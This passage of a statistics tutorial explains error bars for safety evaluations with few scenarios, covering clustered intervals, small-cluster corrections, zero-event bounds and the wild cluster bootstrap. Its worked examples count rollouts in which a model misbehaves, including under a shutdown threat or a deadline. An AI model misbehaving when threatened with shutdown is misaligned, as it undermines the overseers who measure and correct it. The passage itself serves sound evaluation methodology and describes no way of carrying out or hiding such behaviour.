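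Switching to the Wilson interval does not fix the clustering problem. For 144 misbehaving rollouts out of 600, the Wilson interval runs from 20.8% to 27.6%, almost the same as the pooled normal interval of 20.6% to 27.4%. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models reason in games, reports both Wilson intervals and intervals from a bootstrap that resampled whole experimental conditions. The bootstrap intervals were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals for individual models and 7.6 times as wide for all models pooled, and the paper plots the wider interval wherever the two disagree.

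### Too few groups

A standard error computed across scenarios is itself an estimate, and with only six scenarios it is imprecise. The observed standard deviation between the six rates is 26.4 points, and its 95% interval under normal theory runs from 16 to 65 points. The top of that range is impossible for rates between 0 and 100%. When the scenarios in an experiment happen to have similar rates, the standard error is too small, and the multiplier of 1.96 does not correct for this.

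Bowyer and colleagues tested how much this matters in a second experiment, which simulated 2, 6, 20 and 60 groups of five questions (10, 30, 100 and 300 answers). Each group had its own true rate, scattered around an overall rate, and the amount of scatter varied between simulated data sets. The typical intraclass correlation was around 0.6, higher than the 0.38 in the six-scenario example.

With few groups, Miller's clustered interval and a bootstrap that resampled whole groups both fell short of their intended coverage. With two groups, the worst methods on the paper's graph missed the intended coverage by more than 50 percentage points. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own rate had about the right coverage at every size.

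This last result needs more caution than the one for ungrouped answers. The researchers again tested true overall rates that don't match the model's assumption, and the Bayesian intervals stayed close to ideal. But when they fixed the overall rate, they still drew the amount of scatter between groups from the distribution that the Bayesian model assumes, and they describe no test with a different one. Two or six groups provide little information about the scatter, so the interval depends heavily on that assumption. The experiment shows that the normal interval fails with few groups, but not how well the Bayesian one would do if the real scatter were very different.

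*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found the same failure in real benchmark results. One benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, turns school mathematics problems into templates and produces many variants of each. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and checked how often 95% intervals contained the score on the full pool. The naive interval treats all 100 problems as independent, while the bootstrap interval comes from resampling whole templates.

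| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage, naive | Coverage, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The naive intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row, even though scores varied more than three times as much in the last row as in the first. Resampling templates corrected most of the problem with 20 templates but only part of it with ten.

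With still fewer groups, the corrected interval can have worse coverage than the naive one. Qiu also drew sets of 40 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software repositories. A bootstrap over repositories had a coverage of 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With two repositories, each resample contains the first one twice, the second one twice, or one of each, so the interval stretches from one repository's score to the other's, and the true average is about as likely to lie outside it as inside. With one repository, there is nothing to resample, so the interval has no width. The naive interval still had a coverage of 83% with one repository, because tasks from the same repository were only weakly correlated.

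Qiu's remedy is to estimate the intraclass correlation from earlier results or a pilot study, calculate the design effect from it, and multiply the width of the naive interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated sets, including those with a single repository. For a more lenient score, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, coverage with ten templates was only 76%.

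The remedy suits benchmarks with many earlier results. A team that writes six new scenarios for a new behaviour rarely has them, and a correlation borrowed from a different behaviour may be badly wrong.

### Three intervals for the six-scenario average

For the six-scenario average of 24%, the normal interval runs from 20.6% to 27.4% when the standard error is computed from pooled rollouts, and from 2.9% to 45.1% when it is computed across scenarios.

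The usual correction for a standard error estimated from few numbers is to use the t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal curve. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, here one less than the number of scenarios. Six scenarios give five degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 2.57 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from −3.7% to 51.7%. If scenario rates followed a normal curve, intervals using 1.96 would cover the true mean rate 89% of the time with six scenarios and 70% with two, while intervals using the t multiplier would cover it 95% of the time with two or more.

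| Method | What it treats as independent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 600 rollouts | 20.6–27.4% |
| Normal | 6 scenarios | 2.9–45.1% |
| t, 5 degrees of freedom | 6 scenarios | below zero–51.7% |

Bowyer and colleagues found that t intervals had better coverage than normal intervals, but dismissed them as "clearly not useful" because they were wider than 1 on small sets, noting that an interval from 0 to 1 is always right. However, they tested t intervals only on the difference between two models' rates. That difference can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so an interval must be at least 2 wide to cover the whole range. With three answers per model, some of their t intervals were much wider than 2, and so useless. With ten answers, the widest were about 1.25, which is imprecise but still rules out some values.

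The criticism is fair for yes-or-no answers from a single scenario, where Wilson intervals are both shorter and more reliable. But Wilson's formula relies on the variance of a yes-or-no outcome following from its rate, and an average over scenario rates doesn't determine how much those rates vary. The evaluator has to estimate that variation from six numbers, and a width of 55 points may be correct. A shorter interval would require more scenarios or an assumption about how the rates vary.

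The t interval also has weaknesses, because the six rates do not look like draws from a normal distribution. Most are low and one is very high. With data like these, t intervals tend to miss by falling below the true average, and their coverage is probably somewhat below 95%. The lower limit is also negative, which is impossible for a rate. One repair is to compute the interval on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert the limits back to rates. The average of 24% becomes −1.15, its standard error becomes 0.108/(0.24 × 0.76) = 0.59, and the resulting interval runs from 6% to 59%. This interval stays between 0% and 100% and extends further above the average than below it, but it is also approximate. Both methods are defensible, and the seven-point difference between their upper limits suggests that six scenarios establish little about the true average.

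Reporting the t interval, cut off at zero, next to the six separate rates seems better than giving no interval. A reader who sees only "24%" will probably imagine a range much narrower than 0 to 52%. Some statisticians would still give no interval. The software that accompanies *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cutoff that Arawjo based loosely on simulations. Applied to scenarios, this rule would avoid giving false precision to a rough calculation, but it would leave many safety experiments without error bars.

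### When no rollout shows the behaviour

Most of these methods fail when the observed rate is zero, which is the result safety evaluators often hope for. If the rate had been zero in all six scenarios, the standard deviation of the six rates would also be zero, and the normal, clustered, t and bootstrap intervals would all run from 0% to 0%.

A usable upper limit is the highest true rate at which a clean result would not be surprising. If the model misbehaves in each rollout independently with probability p, the chance of 600 clean rollouts is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 0.5%, which is the one-sided 95% upper limit. The limit is one-sided because the lower limit is zero anyway. For N clean rollouts, the upper limit is approximately 3/N, here 3/600. It is valid for the average rate on these six scenarios.

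An interval for scenarios in general has to be calculated from six observations, one per scenario. Suppose that a share q of all the scenarios the evaluator might have written would show the behaviour at least once in 100 rollouts. The chance that none of six randomly chosen scenarios shows it is (1 − q)⁶, which stays above 5% until q reaches 39%. So the experiment can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that more than a third of scenarios would show the behaviour.

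The upper limit for the average rate over all scenarios is also 39%. The extreme case is a model that always misbehaves in 39% of scenarios and never in the rest. More rollouts per scenario do not lower this limit, which would be the same if each of the six scenarios had only one clean rollout. Running 100 rollouts does give more information about the individual scenarios, since a scenario that stays clean 100 times probably has a rate below 3%.

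An average of 39% is a worst case, and most evaluators would consider it unlikely. They can get a smaller upper limit by assuming that the behaviour clusters about as strongly as in the original example, where 600 rollouts were equivalent to roughly 16 independent ones. Sixteen clean observations give an upper limit of 17%. But six clean scenarios contain no evidence about how strongly the behaviour clusters, so the 17% limit depends entirely on that assumption. If the behaviour needs an unusual trigger, it may cluster far more strongly than in the original example.

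Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an evaluator needs 299 clean trials to exclude a harm rate of 1% with a 5% chance of error, assuming the trials are approximately independent. The 600 rollouts are more than enough for a claim about the six scenarios themselves. But a claim that fewer than 1% of scenarios provoke the behaviour would require 299 clean scenarios.

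Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift belief between two specific harm rates. With candidate rates of 1% and 0.5%, 600 clean independent trials reduce the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 20, while six reduce them by only 3%. The experiment provides only six trials for judging whether 1% or 0.5% of scenarios provoke the behaviour.

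## Using cluster-robust standard errors when clusters are few

The t interval for the six-scenario average needs only the six rates. Other questions need a regression, which predicts each rollout's score from features such as prompt version or task length. The usual error bar for a regression on clustered data is the cluster-robust standard error. It allows rollouts of the same scenario to be correlated in any way and assumes only that different scenarios are independent, but it is justified only when there are many clusters. With few clusters it tends to be too small, and tests based on it produce too many false positives. Econometricians call this the few-clusters problem.

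### How the sandwich estimator works

A residual is the difference between what a rollout did and what the regression predicted. The simplest regression predicts the overall average, 0.24, for every rollout. A misbehaving rollout then has a residual of 0.76, and a harmless one has a residual of −0.24.

The cluster-robust variance uses the sum of the residuals within each scenario. In the six-scenario example, these sums are −24, −20, −14, −2, 14 and 46. Their squares add up to 3,488. Dividing by 600² gives a variance of 0.0097, and so a standard error of 9.8 percentage points.

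The method sums the residuals within each scenario before squaring, so it accounts for correlation between rollouts of the same scenario without needing a model of that correlation. If all 600 rollouts were independent, positive and negative residuals would mostly cancel within a scenario, and a typical sum would be about 4 in either direction. Sums as large as 46 show that residuals from the same scenario tend to have the same sign.

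If the regression includes a feature x, such as whether the prompt contains a warning, each residual û is first multiplied by x̃, the difference between that rollout's x and the average x. The variance of the feature's estimated effect is then

variance = Σ over scenarios (Σ over rollouts x̃û)² / (Σ over all rollouts x̃²)²

With several features, the squared sums become a matrix between two copies of another matrix, so statisticians call this the sandwich estimator. Miller's clustered formula is the same calculation written differently, and also gives 9.8 points for the 600 rollouts.

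### Shrunken residuals and the wrong multiplier

The sandwich standard error is 9.8 points, smaller than the 10.8 points calculated across the six scenario rates, because each scenario pulls the fitted average towards itself. The scenario with 70 misbehaving rollouts lies 55 points above the average of the other five, but only 46 points above the average of all six, which it raises. For a plain average over G clusters of equal size, this effect multiplies the expected variance estimate by (G − 1)/G, here 5/6. Multiplying the variance estimate by G/(G − 1) corrects this exactly and brings the standard error back to 10.8. Most software applies this factor, and the corrected version is called CR1 (or CV1).

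The other fault is that the multiplier of 1.96 is too small for a standard error estimated from few clusters. The table separates the effects of the two faults for a plain average. It shows how often a test with an intended false-positive rate of 5% would wrongly reject a true hypothesis if the cluster averages were normally distributed.

| Clusters | Shrunken residuals, correct multiplier | Unbiased variance, 1.96 | Shrunken residuals, 1.96 |
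|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 19% | 25% |
| 6 | 7% | 11% | 13% |
| 12 | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| 30 | 5% | 6% | 6% |

The multiplier causes more of the error here than the bias in the variance does. Pesaran and Xie (2026) likewise warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* that removing this bias is not enough to make a test valid. A plain average is also the easiest case, because every cluster contributes equally to it.

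### False positives with five to thirty clusters

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, measured the problem by running regressions on simulated data. Each group had 30 observations, and the outcome depended on one feature, whose true effect was 1. The feature and the error were each the sum of a part shared by the whole group and a part specific to each observation, all drawn from the same normal distribution, so half the variance of each lay between groups. For each number of groups, they simulated 1,000 data sets, tested at the 5% level whether the effect was 1, and counted how often each method wrongly rejected that value.

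| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups | 30 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 42.6% | 47.9% | 49.0% | 47.2% |
| Cluster-robust | 19.5% | 13.2% | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| CR3 (jackknife type) | 8.8% | 8.4% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| Pairs bootstrap standard error | 15.2% | 12.2% | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| Pairs bootstrap-t | 8.1% | 8.2% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap-t | 5.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

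The first four methods compare the estimate with 1.96 standard errors. The pairs bootstrap creates artificial data sets by resampling whole groups, and the wild cluster bootstrap creates them by flipping the signs of whole groups' residuals. Their "t" versions replace 1.96 with a cutoff calculated from these data sets. With only 1,000 simulations, differences of about a point between methods may be due to chance.

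With five groups, a statistic that followed the t distribution with three degrees of freedom would exceed 1.96 in absolute value in 14.5% of data sets. This accounts for most of the excess over 5% in the cluster-robust false positive rate of 19.5%, and shrunken residuals probably account for the rest. Even a standard error based on the true correlation structure of the simulated data gave false positives 13.0% of the time. CR3 did better because it tends to overstate the variance, which partly makes up for 1.96 being too small a multiplier.

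When errors were treated as independent, adding groups did not lower the false-positive rate, and adding observations to each group raised it. With ten groups, the rate was 10.6% for groups of 2, 26.8% for groups of 10 and 67.9% for groups of 100. An evaluator who treats rollouts as independent and runs more of them per group to be safe will therefore make more false claims. With cluster-robust standard errors, the rate stayed between 11% and 14% across these group sizes.

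Cameron and colleagues also replaced 1.96 with 2.31, the multiplier for eight degrees of freedom, in the simulations with ten groups. This lowered the false-positive rate from 12.9% to 8.2% for the ordinary cluster-robust method and from 9.0% to 5.4% for CR3, which is close to the intended 5%. But the data in these simulations were well behaved. When the size of the errors depended on the feature, CR3 with 1.96 gave 13.8% false positives with five groups, while the wild bootstrap gave 5.3%.

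Software for language-model evaluations may not correct for this. The library presented in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) computes its clustered interval by resampling whole clusters, and the paper describes no adjustment for having few of them. For a plain average, this resampling gives the uncorrected standard error of 9.8 points, so an evaluator with six scenarios should expect an interval that is too narrow.

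### Correcting the residuals and the degrees of freedom

The simplest fix is to keep CR1 and use the t multiplier with G − 1 degrees of freedom, as for the six-scenario average. Stata does this by default. The method is an approximation for anything other than a plain average, and MacKinnon and colleagues warn that it is often not nearly cautious enough. The proof for regressions assumes that clusters are of equal size and that dependence within each cluster is limited. Even the simplest model of clustering, where each scenario shifts the rate of all its rollouts by the same amount, violates the assumption of limited dependence.

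CR2 and CR3 go further by enlarging each cluster's residuals according to how much fitting the model has shrunk them. Both come from *Bias Reduction in Standard Errors for Linear Regression with Multi-Stage Samples* (Bell and McCaffrey, 2002), which deals with surveys that sample places first and then people within them. Bell and McCaffrey found that the usual standard errors can be far too small when a survey samples few places, or when an estimate depends mainly on a few of them.

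CR2 calculates the shrinkage from a working model of the errors, for example that they are independent and have equal variance. If the model is right, the variance estimate is exactly unbiased. Pustejovsky and Tipton (2016), in *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing*, concede that relying on a model seems to defeat the purpose of a method whose appeal is that it needs none. But they say that CR2 usually removes much of the bias even when the working model is wrong, and that the model matters less as clusters are added.

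CR3 is a jackknife, so it re-estimates the result with each cluster left out in turn. With six scenarios, this gives averages of 28.8, 28.0, 26.8, 24.4, 21.2 and 14.8%. Their squared distances from 24 add up to 139.5. Multiplying by (G − 1)/G, or 5/6, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 10.8 points. The leave-one-out averages are worth publishing anyway, since they show how much the result depends on any one scenario.

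For this plain average, CR1, CR2 and CR3 are all 10.8 points. They differ when clusters have different sizes, or when a feature is spread unevenly over them. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) compared them on such data, with 400,000 simulated data sets per setting. One setting had 84 clusters, the largest about seven times the size of the smallest, and some extreme values of the feature under test. The false-positive rates there were 9.0% for CR1, 7.2% for CR2 and 5.5% for CR3. All three tests used G − 1 degrees of freedom, though the advocates of CR2 recommend using it with a different number.

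That number is the Satterthwaite approximation. The degrees of freedom of a t distribution reflect how noisy the variance estimate is, so Bell and McCaffrey proposed to calculate them from that noise:

degrees of freedom = 2 × (expected variance estimate)² / (variance of the variance estimate)

The working model supplies both quantities needed to calculate the degrees of freedom. Pustejovsky and Tipton explain that the degrees of freedom equal G − 1, where G is the number of clusters, if the feature has the same distribution in every cluster, such as when half the rollouts of every scenario contain the warning. The degrees of freedom can be much lower if the feature is concentrated in a few clusters, as in a study of 48 US states where only a tenth adopted a policy.

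In the simulations they review, the test's false-positive rate was nearly always at or below 5% when the test had more than four or five degrees of freedom. Six scenarios give at most five degrees of freedom, so a typical safety experiment is at the edge of the range where the test has performed well, even when the design is perfectly balanced.

Pesaran and Xie propose a further correction that makes the relative bias shrink in proportion to 1/G², rather than 1/G as with CR1, CR2 and CR3. Doubling the number of clusters then roughly quarters the bias instead of halving it. In their simulations, the corrected test generally beat tests based on the older standard errors and did about as well as the wild bootstrap and a recent jackknife test by Bruce Hansen, but no method was best in every experiment. When very few clusters have the condition under study, their corrected variance can be negative.

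### One estimate per scenario

Ibragimov and Müller, in *t-Statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference* (2010), estimate the effect separately in each cluster and run an ordinary t-test on the estimates, which avoids the sandwich estimator. In the earlier comparison of two models, the six differences averaged 5 points, with a standard error of 4.2. With the t multiplier of 2.57, the interval runs from −6 to 16 points instead of −3 to 13.

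The method relies on a theorem by Bakirov and Székely. For independent, normally distributed estimates, a t-test at the 5% level or stricter has a false-positive rate no higher than intended, even if their variances differ. One scenario can therefore have 500 rollouts and another 50 without invalidating the test. The average weights every scenario equally, which is usually what an evaluator wants.

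The guarantee does not cover every significance level. *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (2019) describes an adjusted permutation test for some combinations of significance level and number of clusters where the t-test does not apply.

Normality is a more serious restriction. MacKinnon and colleagues object that averages within a cluster become normal only if dependence inside the cluster fades as the cluster grows, which cannot happen if the whole cluster shares a shift. In a safety experiment, a hundred rollouts are usually enough to make the rollout noise in one scenario's estimate roughly normal, unless the behaviour is very rare or nearly universal. But the true effects also vary from scenario to scenario, and no number of rollouts makes that variation normal. A claim about scenarios in general must therefore also assume that true effects are roughly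 normally distributed across scenarios. Müller (2020) notes in *A More Robust t-Test* that even moderately heavy tails, meaning occasional extreme values, can make a t-test on few observations unreliable, and that with clustered data the number of observations is the number of clusters.

Six differences are too few to show whether the assumption holds. Still, this is probably the analysis to start with when an experiment runs both conditions in every scenario, because it requires no regression software and a reader can redo it from six published numbers.

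### Why no number of clusters is always enough

Researchers sometimes treat 50 clusters as enough for ordinary cluster-robust inference, but MacKinnon and colleagues say there is "no magic number". CR1 with the t distribution is fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases, but can be unreliable with 200 or more in unfavourable ones. Reliability also depends on how evenly the clusters contribute to the estimate.

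Cluster-robust standard errors can be unreliable when clusters differ greatly in size. In one set of simulations, where a single cluster held half of all the observations, the false-positive rate of a 5% test rose as more small clusters were added, and approached 50% at 201 clusters. A study of state corporate law that clusters by state would have similarly unequal clusters, because about half of all US incorporations are in Delaware. Very small clusters are harmless in themselves. A sample with 25 large clusters and 15 tiny ones behaves like a sample of 25 clusters, but one with 5 large clusters and 15 tiny ones behaves like a sample of 5.

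Something similar happens when an evaluator runs the most interesting scenario more often than the others. Suppose the scenario with a 70% rate had 1,000 rollouts and the other five still had 100 each. That scenario would get two thirds of the weight, and the pooled rate would be 52%. If all scenario rates vary equally around a common average, the CR1 variance would on average be only 23% of the true variance, and the standard error would typically be less than half of what it should be. Averaging the six scenario rates avoids the problem and returns the estimate to 24%.

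The error can also go the other way. Pesaran and Xie work through an example with ten control clusters and ten treated clusters. Nine of the treated clusters have 20 observations each, and one has 200. If observations have a correlation of 0.3 within all ten treated clusters, the sandwich estimator understates those clusters' contribution to the variance by 65%. If only the observations within the nine small ones are correlated, it overstates that contribution by 12%. An analyst who does not know the correlations cannot tell from the cluster sizes which error to expect.

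### Conditions that vary within scenarios and conditions that do not

An experiment can vary a condition, such as a warning about monitoring, within every scenario or include it in only some scenarios. These two designs provide very different amounts of evidence even if both have six scenarios and 600 rollouts.

Cameron and colleagues simulated versions of both designs with ten groups. When the feature was constant within each group, the false positive rate was 77.0% if errors were treated as independent and 18.3% with cluster-robust standard errors. When the feature varied independently across observations, the rates were 5.4% and 10.3%, respectively. In that case, a group's shared error affects observations with high and low values of the feature alike, so it largely cancels.

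The simulated feature had the same effect in every group, so the 5.4% does not justify treating rollouts as independent whenever a condition varies within scenarios. The t-test on one estimate per scenario also allows for effects that differ between scenarios.

The next table compares designs for six scenarios with equal numbers of rollouts, assuming that the warning has no effect on average and that all scenarios are equally variable. The second column gives the ratio of the CR1 standard error to the true one, based on CR1's expected variance. The other columns give the Satterthwaite degrees of freedom for CR2 and the multiplier that replaces 1.96.

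| Scenarios with the warning | CR1 standard error, share of true value | Degrees of freedom | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six, in half the rollouts of each | 100% | 5 | 2.6 |
| Three of six | 89% | 4 | 2.8 |
| Two of six | 84% | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| One of six | 40% | none | none |

With only one treated scenario (one that has the condition), the regression fits that scenario's rate exactly because one parameter applies to it alone. The scenario's residuals therefore sum to zero, and it contributes nothing to the sandwich variance estimate. The standard error then reflects only the uncertainty about the control scenarios, as if the treated scenario's rate were known to be typical of all scenarios with the condition.

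If only one of the six scenarios, the one with the 70% rate, included a shutdown threat, the estimated effect of the threat would be 55 points, because the other five scenarios average 14.8%. The CR1 standard error would be 6.8 points, which puts the estimate eight standard errors from zero. But if scenarios with a threat vary as much as the five without one, the true standard error is about 17 points, 2.5 times as large. Under these conditions, if the threat had no effect, a test with the t multiplier for five degrees of freedom would still find one 36% of the time.

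When only one scenario is treated, adding control scenarios makes the test worse, because the standard error shrinks while the uncertainty about the treated scenario stays the same. With 24 controls, the reported standard error is too small by a factor of five, and 68% of tests are false positives. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that in economic data too, having one treated cluster can easily make the standard error too small by a factor of five or more. Extra controls cannot help because, as Pesaran and Xie show, the variance of the estimated effect is the sum of one term that shrinks with the number of treated clusters and another that shrinks with the number of controls. Both numbers have to grow for the variance to approach zero, so having very few control scenarios is just as bad as having very few treated ones.

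When only one scenario contains a threat, CR2 and CR3 cannot be calculated, because the threat's effect cannot be estimated once the jackknife leaves that scenario out. CR1 can still be calculated, but it produces a misleading number with no sign of the problem.

An analyst with only one treated scenario can still test the difference by assuming a limit on how variable that scenario is relative to the controls, as *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) does. In the shutdown example, assuming equal variability gives an interval that starts at 8 points, so the effect is just significant. If scenarios with a threat vary twice as much as the others, the standard error is 32 points and the effect is no longer significant. With only one threat scenario, the data cannot show which assumption is right.

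Two or three treated scenarios are better than one but still too few for reliable inference. For studies that compare groups before and after a policy change, *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) reports that jackknife standard errors always did much better than the usual ones but could still produce far too many false positives when few clusters were treated. With two treated clusters and an effect that varied greatly between clusters, none of the tests Pesaran and Xie tried had any power to detect it.

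With several scenarios on each side, an evaluator can run a two-sample t-test on the scenario rates. *Inference with few heterogeneous clusters* (Ibragimov and Müller, 2016) extends this test to clusters of unequal variability. The test accounts for the uncertainty properly but does not reduce it. Scenario rates in the six-scenario example have a standard deviation of 26 points, so a comparison of three scenarios with three others has a standard error of about 22 points. The comparison of two models within the same six scenarios had a standard error of 4.2 points.

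Evaluators should therefore vary a condition within every scenario whenever they can, for example by writing two versions of each scenario that differ only in the threat. Some features, such as whether a story takes place in a hospital or a bank, can't be varied within a scenario. For those, matching the 4.2 points would take nearly 80 scenarios of each kind.

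## Testing a difference with the wild cluster bootstrap

When every scenario runs both with and without a condition, an evaluator can test whether the difference might be due to chance. The usual test statistic is the cluster-robust t statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its cluster-robust standard error. With few scenarios, neither the normal distribution nor the t distribution reliably describes how large this statistic gets when the condition has no effect. The wild cluster bootstrap estimates that distribution from the data instead. It builds many artificial data sets in which the condition has no effect, calculates the t statistic in each, and counts how many are at least as large as the real one. Cameron and colleagues introduced the method in 2008, and it kept false positives close to 5% in their simulations.

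### The algorithm

Statisticians call the hypothesis that the condition has no effect the null hypothesis. Roodman, MacKinnon and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Wild*, give the algorithm for regressions in general. Applied to scenarios and rollouts, it has seven steps:

1. Fit the regression to all rollouts and calculate the t statistic for the condition's effect, using a cluster-robust standard error.
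2. Fit the regression again with the effect forced to be zero. This imposes the null hypothesis.
3. Keep the residuals from the second fit.
4. Toss a fair coin for each scenario. Heads leaves all its residuals unchanged, and tails reverses the sign of every one of them.
5. Add these residuals to the predictions of the second fit. The sums are the outcomes in an artificial data set.
6. Fit the full regression to the artificial data and calculate the t statistic exactly as in step 1.
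7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 many times. The two-sided p-value is the share of artificial t statistics that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

All rollouts of a scenario get the same sign because this preserves the correlation between them. If a scenario's residuals are mostly positive, a flip makes them mostly negative, but they are still correlated. Each artificial data set also contains every scenario exactly once, whereas the pairs bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters, may draw one scenario three times and leave out another. MacKinnon and colleagues think this difference partly explains why the wild bootstrap is more accurate.

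They recommend at least 9,999 repetitions. Using 9,999 rather than 10,000 avoids a small error in the false positive rate. If the null hypothesis is true, the real t statistic is equally likely to take any rank when sorted with the artificial ones. With 19 artificial statistics, it ranks highest one time in 20, which is exactly 5%, but with 20 it ranks highest one time in 21.

### Six scenarios with and without a deadline

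Suppose the evaluator adds a tight deadline to each of the six scenarios and runs each new version 100 times.

| Scenario | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without deadline (%) | 0 | 4 | 10 | 22 | 38 | 70 | 24 |
| With deadline (%) | 2 | 9 | 18 | 34 | 53 | 67 | 30.5 |
| Change (points) | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 15 | −3 | 6.5 |

The changes have a standard deviation of 6.6 points, so the standard error of their average is 2.69 and the t statistic is 2.41. The normal curve gives a p-value of 0.016, and the t distribution with five degrees of freedom gives 0.061. An evaluator would therefore conclude that deadlines increase misbehaviour only if they used the normal curve.

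Scenario 4 shows what the bootstrap does. If the regression gives each scenario its own baseline, the second fit predicts a rate of 28% in both conditions. The residuals then average −6 points without the deadline and +6 points with it. Reversing their signs produces an artificial scenario with a rate of 34% without the deadline and 22% with it. This swaps the rates of the two conditions, so the change of 12 points becomes −12.

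Each artificial data set therefore contains the same six changes with random signs. There are only 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs, so the computer can go through all of them instead of drawing at random. These patterns have the largest t statistics:

| Changes with a minus sign | Average change | t |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 3.56 |
| The 2 | 6.8 | 2.71 |
| The 3 (the real data) | 6.5 | 2.41 |
| The 2 and the 3, or the 5 alone | 5.8 | 1.96 |

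Every pattern also has a mirror image with all signs reversed, so six of the 64 have a t statistic at least as far from zero as 2.41. The p-value is 6/64, or 0.094. Two of those six are the real data and their mirror image, which tie with the real result. If ties were not counted, the p-value would be 4/64, or 0.063.

For a paired experiment with equal numbers of rollouts, the wild cluster bootstrap is thus identical to a simpler procedure, the sign-flip test, which needs no regression. Nor does it matter whether the evaluator ranks the patterns by t statistic or by average change. If S is the sum of the G changes and Q is the sum of their squares, then

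t² = (G − 1)S² / (GQ − S²)

Flipping signs changes S but leaves Q at 471, so a pattern with a larger total change always has a larger t statistic.

The sign-flip test is exact if the scenarios are independent and, under the null hypothesis, each change, whatever its size, is as likely to be positive as negative. All 64 sign patterns are then equally likely, and the chance of a p-value of 0.094 or less is no more than 9.4%. The changes need not follow a normal distribution or be equally variable. *The Wild Bootstrap with a "Small" Number of "Large" Clusters*, by Canay, Santos and Shaikh, gives the general version of this result for regressions in which the null hypothesis fixes every coefficient.

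Symmetry holds automatically if the deadline makes no difference in any scenario, because the labels "with" and "without" are then arbitrary. It has to be assumed if the null hypothesis is only that the average effect over many scenarios is zero. Suppose a deadline lowered the rate by 2 points in 90% of scenarios and raised it by 18 points in the other 10%. The average effect would be zero. Ignoring rollout noise, six randomly chosen scenarios would all show a decrease 53% of the time. The p-value would then be 2/64, or 0.031, and the test would reject a true null hypothesis. The ordinary t-test would do no better.

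### Why the null is imposed and t statistics are compared

A p-value describes what would happen if the null hypothesis were true, so it makes sense to build artificial data under that hypothesis. An unrestricted version of the bootstrap skips the second fit, uses the residuals from the first, and tests in each artificial data set whether the effect equals the original estimate, here 6.5 points. This is valid when there are many clusters, but the residuals tend to be too small because the first fit adjusts the effect to match the data.

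After subtracting 6.5, the six changes become −4.5, −1.5, 1.5, 5.5, 8.5 and −9.5. No combination of signs can make their average larger than 5.2, so an analyst who compared averages would find none as large as the real 6.5 and would report a p-value of zero. Comparing t statistics avoids this error in this example, because the artificial standard errors are also smaller. Six of the 64 patterns have a t statistic beyond 2.41, which gives a p-value of 0.094, the same as with the null imposed.

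The t statistic also helps with a more general problem, which is that with few clusters the cluster-robust standard error is usually too small by an unknown factor. MacKinnon and colleagues explain that it is often too small in the artificial data for the same reasons and by a similar factor, so the distribution of the artificial t statistics is distorted in about the same way as that of the real one. Multiplying every standard error by the same constant, as CR1 does, doesn't change the bootstrap p-value.

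Roodman and colleagues suggest running both the restricted and unrestricted versions as a check. The restricted p-value is often slightly larger, and a wide gap between the two p-values may mean that neither is reliable. The algorithm is designed not to produce a standard error. Canay and colleagues advise against using the standard deviation of the artificial estimates as the standard error in an ordinary t-test, because such a test has no theoretical justification when the number of clusters is small and fixed.

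### Turning the test into an interval

A 95% interval consists of all the effect sizes that the test does not reject at the 5% level. To test an effect of, say, 1 point, the evaluator subtracts 1 from every change and runs the sign-flip test on what is left.

With six scenarios, the p-value is a multiple of 2/64, so it falls below 5% only when the real pattern and its mirror image are the two most extreme. This happens only if all six changes lie on the same side of the effect size under test. The interval therefore runs from the smallest observed change, −3 points, to the largest, 15 points.

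| Method | p-value | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.016 | 1.2 to 11.8 |
| t, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.061 | −0.4 to 13.4 |
| Sign flip, ties not counted | 0.063 | −0.5 to 13.5 |
| Sign flip, ties counted | 0.094 | −3 to 15 |

If the changes are symmetric around the true average effect, the last interval has 62/64 (97%) coverage and the one above it has 60/64 (94%). No sign-flip interval from six scenarios can have exactly 95% coverage. The t interval is close to the sign-flip interval without ties, which is reassuring because the t interval assumes normality and the sign-flip interval assumes only symmetry.

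In larger regressions, imposing the null means building new artificial data for every effect size tested. Roodman and colleagues' program, boottest, makes this fast. It calculates p-values at 25 evenly spaced effect sizes, then searches between neighbouring ones for the effect size where the p-value crosses 5%. It uses the same random signs throughout.

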